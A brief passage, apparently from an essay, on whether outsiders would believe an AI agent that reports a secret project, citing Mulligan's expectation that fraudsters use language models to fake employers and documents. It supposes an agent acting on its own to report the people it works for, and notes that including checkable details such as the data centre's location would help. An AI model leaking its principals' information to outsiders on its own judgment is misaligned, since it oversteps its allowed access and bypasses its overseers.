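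Outsiders might not believe an agent that reported a secret project. Mulligan expects fraudsters to use language models to invent employers and documents, and the agent's message could look like one of these fakes or like a hoax. Investigators would take it more seriously if it included something they could check, such as the location of the data centre.
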